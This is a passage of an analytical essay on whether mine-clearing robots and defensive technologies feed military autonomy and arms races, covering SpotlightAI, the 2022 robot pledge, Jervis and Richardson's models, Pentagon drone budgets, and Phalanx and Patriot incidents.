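SpotlightAI, the program that Norwegian People's Aid tested in its Ukrainian surveys, is a clearer case of technology that began with clearance. Its developer started in February 2021 as Demining Development. Safe Pro Group, an American security company, bought the developer's assets two years later, according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Safe Pro Group now says its AI unit develops technology for "the digital battlefield".

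*Drone-based AI Landmine and UXO Detection and Mapping* lists the HALO Trust, Norwegian People's Aid and the State Special Transport Service, a military body, among the software's users in Ukraine. The company may not have sold the software to all of them, since its annual report describes customers as having the technology "on a limited trial basis".

Safe Pro's AI orders for 2026 passed $5 million by August, with the US Army, the US Air Force and large defence contractors among the buyers (Inside Unmanned Systems' *Safe Pro Group Tops $5 Million in 2026 AI-Powered Drone Threat-Detection Orders*). A subcontract to support humanitarian demining in Ukraine, under a State Department programme, was worth about $180,000 and paid for five toughened laptops with three years of software, according to Pipeline's *Safe Pro Group to Deliver AI Demining Software for Ukraine*. One subcontract doesn't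 represent all humanitarian demand, but the 2026 orders were worth about 28 times as much, which suggests that defence customers will shape the product.

The system mainly gives the Army a faster way to find mines. In a live-fire exercise, a backpack-sized version analysed drone footage, detected scattered mines and sent their positions to commanders for mission planning. The system can also map slopes and vegetation and suggest safer routes through dangerous ground (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Safe Pro Group AI system delivers real-time mine detection*). Safe Pro has also won an award to put its detection software on ground robots for battlefield use (Pulse 2.0's *Safe Pro AI Subsidiary Sales Jump More Than 3,084%*). None of this technology selects people to attack, but it does help troops move through mined ground, which they may do in order to attack.

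By August 2026 the company had analysed more than 2.9 million images from Ukraine and identified over 54,000 threats in them. This data is the valuable part of the product, because an army can't easily buy a similar collection elsewhere. Building one requires a real war that has scattered as many kinds of munition over fields, and people to check what the software finds. Some of the people who used the program in Ukraine and checked its marks worked for charities. Neither the company's annual report nor its announcements give the charities' share of the images, but the charities probably unintentionally helped build a product that armies now use to plan manoeuvres.

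It is less obvious whether that should trouble them. A deminer's photograph may save a soldier's life by helping the software spot a mine in the road. Military orders may also fund the software's continued development, which charities could hardly support with purchases the size of that subcontract. The risk for charities is that a company that earns most of its money from armies will tend to improve what armies need, such as speed and real-time video, before it works on finding every last mine in a field.

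### What clearance took from war

Mine clearance also uses technology developed for war, and defenders of military robotics rely on this in their arguments. Józef Kosacki, a Polish officer, designed a portable mine detector for the Allies during the Second World War, and deminers still use its descendants. Satellite navigation, which lets survey teams record the edge of a minefield, began as an American military project.

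Both of these support the claim that mine clearance has gained from military spending. But neither is a weapon, so they don't support the claim that clearance needed armed robots, let alone autonomous weapons.

The history of SpotlightAI supports the same conclusion. The company behind it already existed a year before Russia's full-scale invasion, and the software works on photographs from ordinary commercial drones. The war gave it an enormous number of mines to photograph and brought money and urgency to the work. It also taught many Ukrainians to fly and repair drones, and some of them may find work in clearance.

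Mine clearance teams in Ukraine would have had drones even if the army had not wanted them as weapons. Camera drones were already a consumer product when the war began, and a survey team needs only a few good ones. Mass production of attack drones probably did make motors, batteries and radios cheaper, and without the military demand, clearance teams might have paid more for their drones and had fewer pilots.

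Ground robots are harder to judge. If Ukraine's factories go on making tens of thousands of them, charities may one day buy surplus vehicles very cheaply and fit them with detectors. That would be a benefit of military robotics, but most of the demand for these robots would have come from the need to carry supplies and the wounded, which doesn't require guns.

### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 six robotics companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. Boston Dynamics, known for its dog-like robot Spot, signed along with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. In their open letter, which Axios published in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), they also promised not to weaponize the software that makes the robots work or help others to do so. Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, said the company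 was worried about people making improvised weapons from robots on general sale. The Robot Report noted that videos had already shown some of the signatories' own robots converted in this way.

The promise was limited. The companies would review customers' plans "when possible", and they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws, according to The Independent. The letter also did not cover unarmed robots that help an army. One of the three machines in AIDED was a Husky, a wheeled robot made by Clearpath and fitted with a metal detector. Using such a robot to find mines for soldiers would not break the promise, even if the soldiers were about to attack.

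Software is even harder to control. Open Robotics was known for ROS, a set of free programs that robot builders worldwide use. Anyone can download it, including a weapons company, so a promise not to help with weapons does little to restrict how the code is used.

Unitree is the most awkward case. By 2023 it held over 60 per cent of the world market for four-legged robots, according to Sun's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots alongside soldiers and armed drones in a joint exercise with Cambodia. Kharon reports that a Chinese soldier told the broadcaster the robot could replace people in reconnaissance and "target strikes". This doesn't prove that Unitree armed the robots or knew how the army would use them. But the company had promised to look into its customers' plans where it could,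 and Chinese law now makes it hard for outsiders to learn whether it did. Kharon quotes Austin Wang as saying that Unitree could not legally disclose the details even if it knew them.

The pledge did not bind companies that had not signed it, such as Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs. Before the pledge, Ghost Robotics had said it would not tell government customers how to use its robots, and arms manufacturers had already mounted guns on them. The pledge may have kept a few companies out of the weapons business, which has some value for their engineers and customers, but it probably did not make armed robots scarce, since Ukrainian volunteers could build a usable chassis in a garage.

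### What weapons gain at the margin

Measuring what clearance work adds to weapons requires a comparison with the weapons armies would have had without it. If a rescue project gives an army a method of reading terrain that its own engineers would have needed another year to write, the project has contributed a year's head start on one component, not the whole combat vehicle.

Armies already pay for nearly all of these components. European defence programmes funded AIDED, iMUGS and CUGS, even where the ideas came from civilian work. Ukraine's military plans to obtain about 50,000 ground robots, according to StrategyPage's *More Ukrainian Ground Combat Droids* (2026). If every humanitarian robotics project had closed in 2015, Ukraine would almost certainly still have armed ground robots, because its soldiers needed supplies and its volunteers had motors and radios.

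Mine clearance probably contributes almost nothing to autonomous weapons, because these weapons must find and select people, vehicles or radars, and clearance robots do not. It contributes a little to remote-controlled armed robots. It could contribute substantially to breaching minefields, since mine-detection data from real battlefields are scarce and charities have helped to produce them. An estimate of the harm should therefore focus mainly on assaults that become easier, some of which will free occupied land.

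This result supports the offset argument less than it might seem to. Because the shared parts are common and easy to buy, neither weapons development nor mine clearance gains much from the other. Anyone who cites the open market to show that mine-clearing robots don't feed the development of autonomous weapons can't also claim that those weapons were needed to produce the robots.

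## How arms races start and what defences do to them

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to one another, so much depends on what each side fears. A mine-clearing robot may make a neighbouring government nervous even if it adds almost nothing to anyone's weapons. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how governments can frighten each other without meaning to.

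A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Some protective measures, such as bars on a house's windows, don't threaten the neighbours. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, and any navy of that size could also seize German trade and cut off German colonies. Two governments that only want to keep what they have can therefore end up arming against each other.

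Jervis compares the position of rival states to a stag hunt. The hunters eat best if they all help to trap the stag, but each will run off after a rabbit if he suspects that another is about to. For a state, the worst outcome is to be disarmed while its rival is armed, and fear of that outcome can be enough to start a race. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building one after comparing what would happen if Britain built, if Russia did and if both did, but it did not mention the possibility that neither would.

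States that can survive a surprise attack have less reason to panic. They can wait to see what a rival does, and they don't have to match every weapon it buys. This is the best theoretical argument that protective technology calms an arms race. But Jervis warns that a state that becomes safe by becoming much stronger than its neighbours can use that safety as a base for exploiting them.

### Jervis's two questions and four worlds

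In Jervis's account, how bad the security dilemma gets depends mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. This depends partly on how much attack and defence cost, and partly on whether it helps to strike first. If a state can cancel each dollar its rival spends on attack by spending less than a dollar on defence, a small response makes it safe again and the arms race slows. If whoever strikes first is likely to win, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

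Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than the facts. Before 1914 most European leaders thought that attack had the advantage, so they reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and rushed to mobilise. The war then showed that trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage.

If the weapons that protect a country are useless for invading another, a government can make itself safer without threatening anyone. It also gets some warning of an attack, because a neighbour planning one has to start buying different weapons. The possible answers to the two questions combine to give four possible worlds.

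| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | The most dangerous world. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914 came close. | States still alarm each other, but each can be fairly safe with modest forces. Jervis thought most of history was like this. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | Peaceful states can avoid threatening others, and aggressors give warning, but aggression may still succeed. | The safest world. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away. |

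### Where the robots fit

A machine can make one of the four worlds more likely than another, but it does not inherently belong to any of them, because the worlds describe relations between states.

Most humanitarian clearance, such as a robot clearing a Cambodian rice field, doesn't make invasion easier. Clearing minefields on a tense border can, because those minefields are barriers. Jervis counts barriers among the most purely defensive things a state can have, since they keep an enemy out and cannot enter the enemy's land. Equipment that is good at destroying barriers is therefore valuable to an attacker. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed on very little, but most accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful for attack.

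A large fleet of fast breaching robots belongs with those tanks and guns. If neighbouring countries couldn't tell whether the fleet was meant for clearing farmland or for an invasion, the fleet would move everyone towards the most dangerous world. Slow robots that search every square metre are more reassuring, because an army that needed to advance quickly would have little use for them.

Missile interceptors do better, at least between states without nuclear weapons. Fixed interceptors around a city should make the safest world more likely if they cost less than the missiles they stop. Mobile interceptors are less reassuring because they can move with an army. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield.

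The reasoning reverses between nuclear powers, where each is safe from the other because either could retaliate after being hit. A government that could shoot down the retaliation might be tempted to strike first, so Jervis classes the defence of cities as offensive. Interceptors around cities may therefore frighten a rival more than any others, even though they would save the most civilians in a nuclear war. Some arms controllers who opposed anti-missile systems around cities accepted them around missile silos, where they would protect the ability to retaliate.

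Attack drones look the same whichever side uses them, so they belong in the top row of the table, but their column is less obvious. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, complained in September 2026 that an enemy can send a $100,000 drone against a $2 billion ship, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). The ship costs as much as 20,000 of those drones.

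Jervis defines an advantage for attack in terms of taking territory, so a cheap drone that can destroy an expensive ship doesn't necessarily favour attack. If the ship is carrying an invasion force, the drone helps the defender, just as Russian drones helped Russia defend against Ukraine's robot assault in November.

In the 1970s, Jervis considered whether new missiles had restored the advantage to defence. The first studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested they had, because a $20,000 missile could destroy a tank costing half a million dollars. Later studies cast doubt on this, and he declined to give a verdict. Similar caution seems wise when judging whether drones favour attack or defence.

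### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, described arms races with a pair of equations. Jervis thought his theory fitted the years before 1914 well. In the simplest version, two identical rivals have arms levels *x* and *y*, which change each year like this:

Change in *x* = *a* × *y* − *m* × *x* + *g*

Change in *y* = *a* × *x* − *m* × *y* + *g*

The number *a* measures how strongly each side reacts to the other's weapons, and *m* measures how much the burden of its own weapons holds it back. The number *g* covers every reason for arming that doesn't depend on the rival's current arsenal, such as an old grievance or a wish for more territory.

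The race settles when neither level is changing. Because the rivals are identical, *x* and *y* are then equal, so *a* × *x* − *m* × *x* + *g* = 0. Rearranging this gives *x* = *g* / (*m* − *a*), as long as *m* is bigger than *a*. The table uses *m* = 0.5 and *g* = 1. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe real countries.

| Reaction to the rival's arms (*a*) | Level at which each side settles |
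|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 or more | Never settles |

At *a* = 0.3, a permanent increase of one unit on one side eventually provokes an increase of 0.6 on the other. That provokes a further 0.36 on the first side, and the reactions shrink until they stop. When *a* is above 0.5, each increase is bigger than the one that provoked it. This resembles Jervis's point about money, since a state that can restore its safety cheaply will react weakly.

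When *a* is 0.3, a little extra fear raises the level of arms more than the same amount of reassurance lowers it. Raising *a* by 0.1 doubles the level, while lowering it by 0.1 cuts the level by only a third.

Demining changes the race only if it alters what the rivals fear or diverts money from arms, because the number of mines cleared doesn't appear in these equations. If robots clear a thousand fields and neither government changes its fears or its budget, both sides stay at 5. Suppose two neighbours clear their border together under mutual inspection, and *a* falls to 0.2. Each then settles at 3.3. If one of them builds a breaching fleet instead and *a* rises to 0.4, each settles at 10, even if the robots remove the same number of mines.

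Diverting money could work in principle. If better uses for the money raised *m* from 0.5 to 0.6, with *a* still at 0.3, each side would settle at 3.3 instead of 5. But governments' spending on all mine action in 2024 equalled about 0.07 per cent of the $1.45 trillion that the US administration requested for its military for 2027. Even if governments doubled that spending and took the whole increase from weapons, their rivals would hardly notice.

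Interceptors affect the two sides differently, so each side needs its own value of *a*. Suppose the defended state feels safer and its reaction falls from 0.3 to 0.2, while its rival decides it needs more missiles to get through and its reaction rises to 0.4. The defended state settles at 4.1 and the rival at 5.3, for a total of 9.4 instead of 10. If the rival's reaction rises to 0.5 instead, they settle at 4.7 and 6.7, for a total of 11.3. The same interceptors can slow the race or speed it up, depending on how strongly the rival reacts, which their owner can't know in advance.

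Richardson's model also describes how many weapons states hold, but does not predict whether they will fight. Two states might settle at a low level of weapons and still go to war by mistake, if those few weapons give an advantage to whoever fires first.

### Speed, false alarms and cheap copies

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argue that autonomous weapons would fuel an arms race and make crises more likely to end in war. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban.

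They argue that a drone that decides for itself has an edge over a remotely piloted one, which loses time while its signals travel and its operator thinks. In a crisis, two hostile states might have swarms of autonomous drones close together. Each swarm's software would have a fraction of a second to determine whether the other was attacking, and waiting could mean losing the whole swarm. If one swarm mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fired, the other would respond to what was now a real attack. The fighting could spread before anyone had time to check.

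Altmann and Sauer take their evidence from civilian software. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. High-speed trading programs played an essential role in the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange in May 2010, which continued until automatic safeguards suspended trading. No authority can halt two hostile armies at once the way an exchange can halt all its traders.

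During the Cold War, people checked warnings of nuclear attack themselves. American and Soviet warning systems gave false alarms, once because sunlight reflected off clouds and once because someone had loaded a training tape. A ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and each time people used those minutes to discover the mistake.

These examples show that programs can drive each other to absurd results, but not how often armed programs would do so. Engineers could also let a swarm dodge without permission but require permission to fire. People aren't always a reliable safeguard either, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Still, Altmann and Sauer's argument doesn't depend on software having worse judgement than people, because losing the minutes in which somebody can notice an error would be dangerous enough.

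Ships' anti-missile guns have had automatic modes for decades without starting a war. That record is somewhat reassuring, but we can learn little from it about two swarms that can hunt each other, because the guns mostly fire at incoming missiles.

Another worry is that autonomous weapons are easy to copy, because autonomy is largely software, which a rival can steal. Altmann and Sauer thought any country developing armed drones could obtain autonomous ones of some military value, and the number of such countries had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. A crude version would be easiest for a group that didn't care whom it killed. Easy copying also weakens the case for building these weapons first, since the lead may not last.

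Rival states might also compete by reducing human control over their weapons, even if neither side buys more of them. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events move faster than people can react. But he conceded that a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force it to reconsider. Such a rival would be hard to identify because, as Altmann and Sauer note, the difference between a remote-controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be a box ticked on a screen. Each government may therefore assume that the other's weapons are autonomous.

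In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing of the subcommittee she chairs that the US military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "was not designed to contemplate", The Cipher Brief reports. This is her judgement rather than a measurement.

Altmann and Sauer also fear deliberate attacks. Robots spare the attacker's soldiers, swarms can be cheap, and a defender may struggle to stop drones coming from every direction. They accept that low cost alone doesn't make a weapon more likely to be used, but they think the combination would give an advantage to whoever attacked first. Swarms that could damage the antennas or command posts on which nuclear forces depend would be especially dangerous, because the mere possibility of such damage would make a nuclear power more nervous. They limit their claim about escalation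 to rivals that both have these weapons. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) concludes that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits.

### The sceptics

Jack Levy, an American political scientist, criticised the concept of offensive advantage that this kind of theory rests on in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984). He found that scholars used the term to mean different things, from how easily an army can take territory to how much it gains by striking first. They also disagreed about which periods of history had favoured attack. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful for theory.

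Doubts about the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons predate Levy. Jervis quotes the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that once his country had fortified its western border, the states of Central Europe would realise that France could not come to their rescue and would change their policies.

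Jervis accepted most of this but still thought the distinction worth making. He agreed with the British foreign secretary John Simon, who argued that practical people could see that some cases fell clearly on one side or the other, even if no fine line could be drawn. Rivals can also reassure each other without classing weapons as offensive or defensive. In 1922 Japan agreed to a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The arrangement, which did not last, was meant to leave each fleet strong enough to defend its home waters but too weak to attack across the ocean.

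Levy's criticism seriously weakens the claim that defensive robots calm arms races in general. It matters much less for a claim about two particular countries, because we can compare what each could do to the other with and without the robots.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI was not an arms race. Rivals in an arms race build up particular weapons unusually fast in response to each other, and armies were then spending too little on AI to fit that description. He also regarded AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

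Scharre saw dangers in the competition. He worried that faster warfare would leave people with less control, and that governments which believed they were in a race would skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Altmann and Sauer see fairly similar dangers, but they define "arms race" more loosely, as rivals making special efforts to get ahead or avoid falling behind. Under that definition, a race can begin while budgets are still small.

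### What governments are spending

The American figures have changed since Scharre wrote. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for the 2027 budget year, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million. An increase that large makes it look as if the United States has suddenly entered a race.

Much of that jump comes from moving programmes into one place. The Pentagon told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request brings together all its work on uncrewed systems, including training and upkeep. A fairer comparison is with the $13.4 billion that officials sought for autonomous systems in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The request is still about four times that figure, a very large increase for one year.

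The money would not all go to autonomous weapons either. The budget documents call the category "autonomous and remotely operated systems", according to DefenseScoop, so it includes drones with human pilots. It also covers systems to protect American military sites from enemy drones, according to *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets*. Marks says all of his group's systems are classified, so outsiders cannot work out how much would go to weapons that choose their own targets.

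Congress may never provide most of the money. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows that only $1 billion of the request is in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. By September the House and the relevant committees had backed the $1 billion, but a Senate committee wanted to limit even that until the Pentagon submitted reports it owed Congress.

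In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through a reconciliation bill (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The money to start his Autonomous Warfare Command was to come from the same bill, whose passage was in doubt (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion reconciliation package was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

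The Senate's draft defence bill would move nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. That sum includes $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile-defence programme and $40.6 billion for new munitions contracts, which appears to leave at most about $19 billion for everything else, too little for the full drone request.

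Weapons take time to buy and build, even after Congress approves the money. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

China publishes a total for its defence budget but no figure for autonomous weapons, and Russia keeps much of its military spending secret. Budgets are also a poor measure of what smaller powers can do. The American request is larger than the entire defence budget of Ukraine, South Korea or Israel, yet Ukraine already uses ground robots on a large scale. A country that copies software or builds cheap drones can join a race without spending much.

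The missing Chinese figures matter most, because a race requires two sides that respond to each other. American officials have mentioned their rivals, but Marks cited what he had seen in Ukraine and the Middle East to explain why losing the money would worry him, and another Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the United States needed to learn from Ukraine's drone battles to protect its own forces. An army might draw those lessons even if China were buying nothing. In Richardson's terms, the lessons could raise *g*, the reasons for arming that don't depend on the rival's arsenal, without changing *a*. Showing that there is a race would require dated figures from both countries and some sign that purchases in one lead to purchases in the other.

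Congress's decision will also affect the strength of Scharre's objection about scale. The full $54.6 billion would be nearly 4 per cent of the requested defence budget, which is hard to call small. The $1 billion alone would be about 0.07 per cent, although the Pentagon funds some other autonomous systems, including uncrewed combat aircraft, outside the group's budget.

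## Autonomous air defence in practice

The case for letting a machine fire without human approval is strongest when a missile is seconds away from a ship. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that both sides of the 2015 argument cited, is designed for that situation. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes it as the inner layer of a ship's defences, for threats that have got past the other layers.

### Ten seconds with a Phalanx

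In an illustrative case with round numbers, a missile skims the waves at 900 metres a second, nearly three times the speed of sound. The gun's radar detects it nine kilometres away, ten seconds before it would reach the ship, and the gun can hit it from 1.5 kilometres.

Phalanx's radar first measures an object's distance, direction and speed. A computer then classifies the object with simple tests, such as whether it is closing on the ship and how fast. Phalanx doesn't check for the coded radio reply that identifies a friendly aircraft, so a friendly plane on the wrong course could pass these tests. In automatic mode, the gun fires at any object that passes. In other modes, it waits for an operator. The gun shoots up to 75 rounds a second at the point where the missile is about to be, while the system tracks both the rounds and the missile and corrects its aim. When the missile is gone, the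 gun stops firing and the system looks for the next one. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* notes that a single mounting does all of this, while many similar guns depend on separate systems.

| Target | Time from detection to the ship | Time before the gun can hit it | Time left after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile, 900 metres a second | 10 seconds | 8.3 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Slower missile, 300 metres a second | 30 seconds | 25 seconds | 5 seconds |
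| Speedboat, 20 metres a second | 7.5 minutes | 6.25 minutes | 75 seconds |

An alert operator who needs five seconds to read the display and press a button could just about approve a shot at one fast missile, but would have no time to check whether the computer was right. The approval would therefore add delay and very little judgement. If two missiles arrived together, even the approval might come too late. The crew therefore has to make the useful decision earlier, when it chooses whether to switch on automatic mode.

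Crews can make a mistake either by leaving a Phalanx gun on standby or by setting it to automatic. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship, killing 37 sailors. In 1991 the USS Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse enemy radar, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. But in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away.

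The argument from time doesn't apply to every target the gun can engage. Newer versions can also fire on helicopters and fast boats, which leave the crew minutes to respond. RTX, the gun's manufacturer, explains in *Last line of defense* that these versions have control stations where operators can identify a target by eye before engaging it.

Air defences on land now have little time to react too. Russia has been attacking Ukraine with jet-powered versions of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that explodes on hitting its target. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* that faster drones can cut a mobile gun crew's reaction time from about a minute to six seconds. By October, Ukraine had more than a dozen AI-guided gun turrets near Kyiv, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds*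 (2026). One Ukrainian developer said that its system automates 95 per cent of an interceptor drone's work, from launch to kill (24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026)). Most of the interceptions counted below still involved people, so the figures are better evidence of how well air defence works than of how much autonomy improves it.

### How much the defences stop

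Nearly every interception rate comes from the defending side. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024 with about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, the Israeli military said it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of them. American officials told reporters that about nine ballistic missiles had hit air bases. That would put the rate at about 97 per cent overall, but no more than 92 per cent for ballistic missiles, which are much harder to stop than drones.

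The gap between official and outside accounts grew in later attacks. In October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, and satellite images showed roughly 30 impacts at a single base, Nevatim. Israel reported stopping about 86 per cent of the missiles in the June 2025 war, but it restricts news of hits on military sites. Researchers at Oregon State University found signs of unannounced damage at five bases. Israel also lets some missiles fall where they will do little harm, so not every impact is a failed interception. The defences clearly stopped most of what threatened Israeli cities, but nobody outside the military can give an exact rate.

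Ukraine publishes much more data. The table combines monthly estimates from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, with later figures for jet drones and ballistic missiles.

| Target | Period in 2026 | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range drones | February | 87% |
| Long-range drones | June | 90% |
| Jet-powered drones | October | about 67% |
| Jet-powered drones | A week in late November | 77% |
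| Ballistic missiles | January to March | 37% |
| Ballistic missiles | April | 17% |
| Ballistic missiles | June | 41% |
| Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | September to November | 8% |

*Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) gives the October figure, and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports the November one from Ukraine's General Staff. In early December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was shooting down 80 per cent of jet drones, but called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation", according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones* (Fenbert, 2026).

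When thousands of drones are launched, a small drop in the interception rate lets hundreds more through. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) reports that interception of the older, propeller-driven drones peaked at around 95 per cent, and that Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May. The German foundation's average for that month was 91.5 per cent. About 375 drones would have got through at the higher rate, and about 640 at the lower.

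The sources agree on the broad trend, but the foundation's analysts also work from the Ukrainian air force's reports, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than independent data would provide. The totals also include decoys. According to Air Force Times (2026), foam and plywood drones make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks, so the rate for all drones may differ from the rate for drones carrying explosives.

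The figure of 8 per cent for ballistic and hypersonic missiles was estimated differently, because the air force reported 26 interceptions but no total for launches. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) compares those interceptions with an outside research group's estimate of 331 launches. If Russia launched only 200, the rate would be 13 per cent, still very low. The rate is probably low because Ukraine has too few missiles for its American-made Patriot systems. NV cites a Financial Times report that the Pentagon was delaying delivery of about 60 missiles.

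Interceptor drones account for much of Ukraine's success in stopping the propeller-driven Shaheds. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) notes that they made about a third of Ukraine's drone interceptions in February. A defence ministry adviser said that one model, the P1-Sun, had shot down more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones by late April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). These numbers are hard to convert into lives saved, since many of the drones would have missed or hit empty buildings. But if the defences had stopped 80 per cent of the drones in June instead of 90, about twice as many would have got through.

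### Running out of interceptors

In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that recent fighting in the war with Iran had further drained American stocks of two expensive interceptors, Patriot and THAAD, the second of which stops ballistic missiles at higher altitude. The United States and its allies might have to take more risks to save what was left (Arab News' *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (2026)). *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) describes how Iran was meanwhile sending drones and ballistic missiles together. Iranian drones got through American defences and did billions of dollars in damage, according to the Kyiv Independent, and Ukrainian specialists went to help protect US bases.

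The shortage also affected Ukraine, which depends on the same Patriot missiles. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), their heavy use against Iran probably explains why Ukraine's ballistic interception rate fell to 17 per cent in April. Firing interceptors to protect people in the Gulf may therefore leave Ukrainian cities exposed.

According to a reported US estimate, Iran still had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles by November, at least half of what it had before the war (בן ארי (2026), in *הערכת המודיעין שסותרת את ההצהרות על "השמדה"*).

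### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide, far longer than a Phalanx operator gets, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

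The British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found a long list of contributory causes:

- The computer's description of an anti-radar missile was too broad, because it covered weapons from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have.
- The rules of engagement did too little to stop the crew from firing at a friendly aircraft.
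- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.
- The battery was waiting for communications equipment and could not see the wider air picture.
- The battery lacked the codes for one friend-or-foe signal, and the Tornado's own equipment for answering such signals had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The aircraft's route took no account of where the Patriots were, and the instructions on flying without a working signal were misleading.

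The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a cause, by which it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. A person, not the machine, made the mistaken decision to fire. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, because the plane's flight path was changing.

US Central Command put more weight on the Tornado's failed transponder and concluded that the missile crew had followed procedure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two findings are compatible. A working transponder would have prevented the accident, but an air defence that kills its own side whenever a transponder fails has too little protection against mistakes.

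Less than two weeks later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005). In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre writes that the Patriot's screen in the F/A-18 case showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to get ready without intending them to fire, but they fired because they were in automatic mode.

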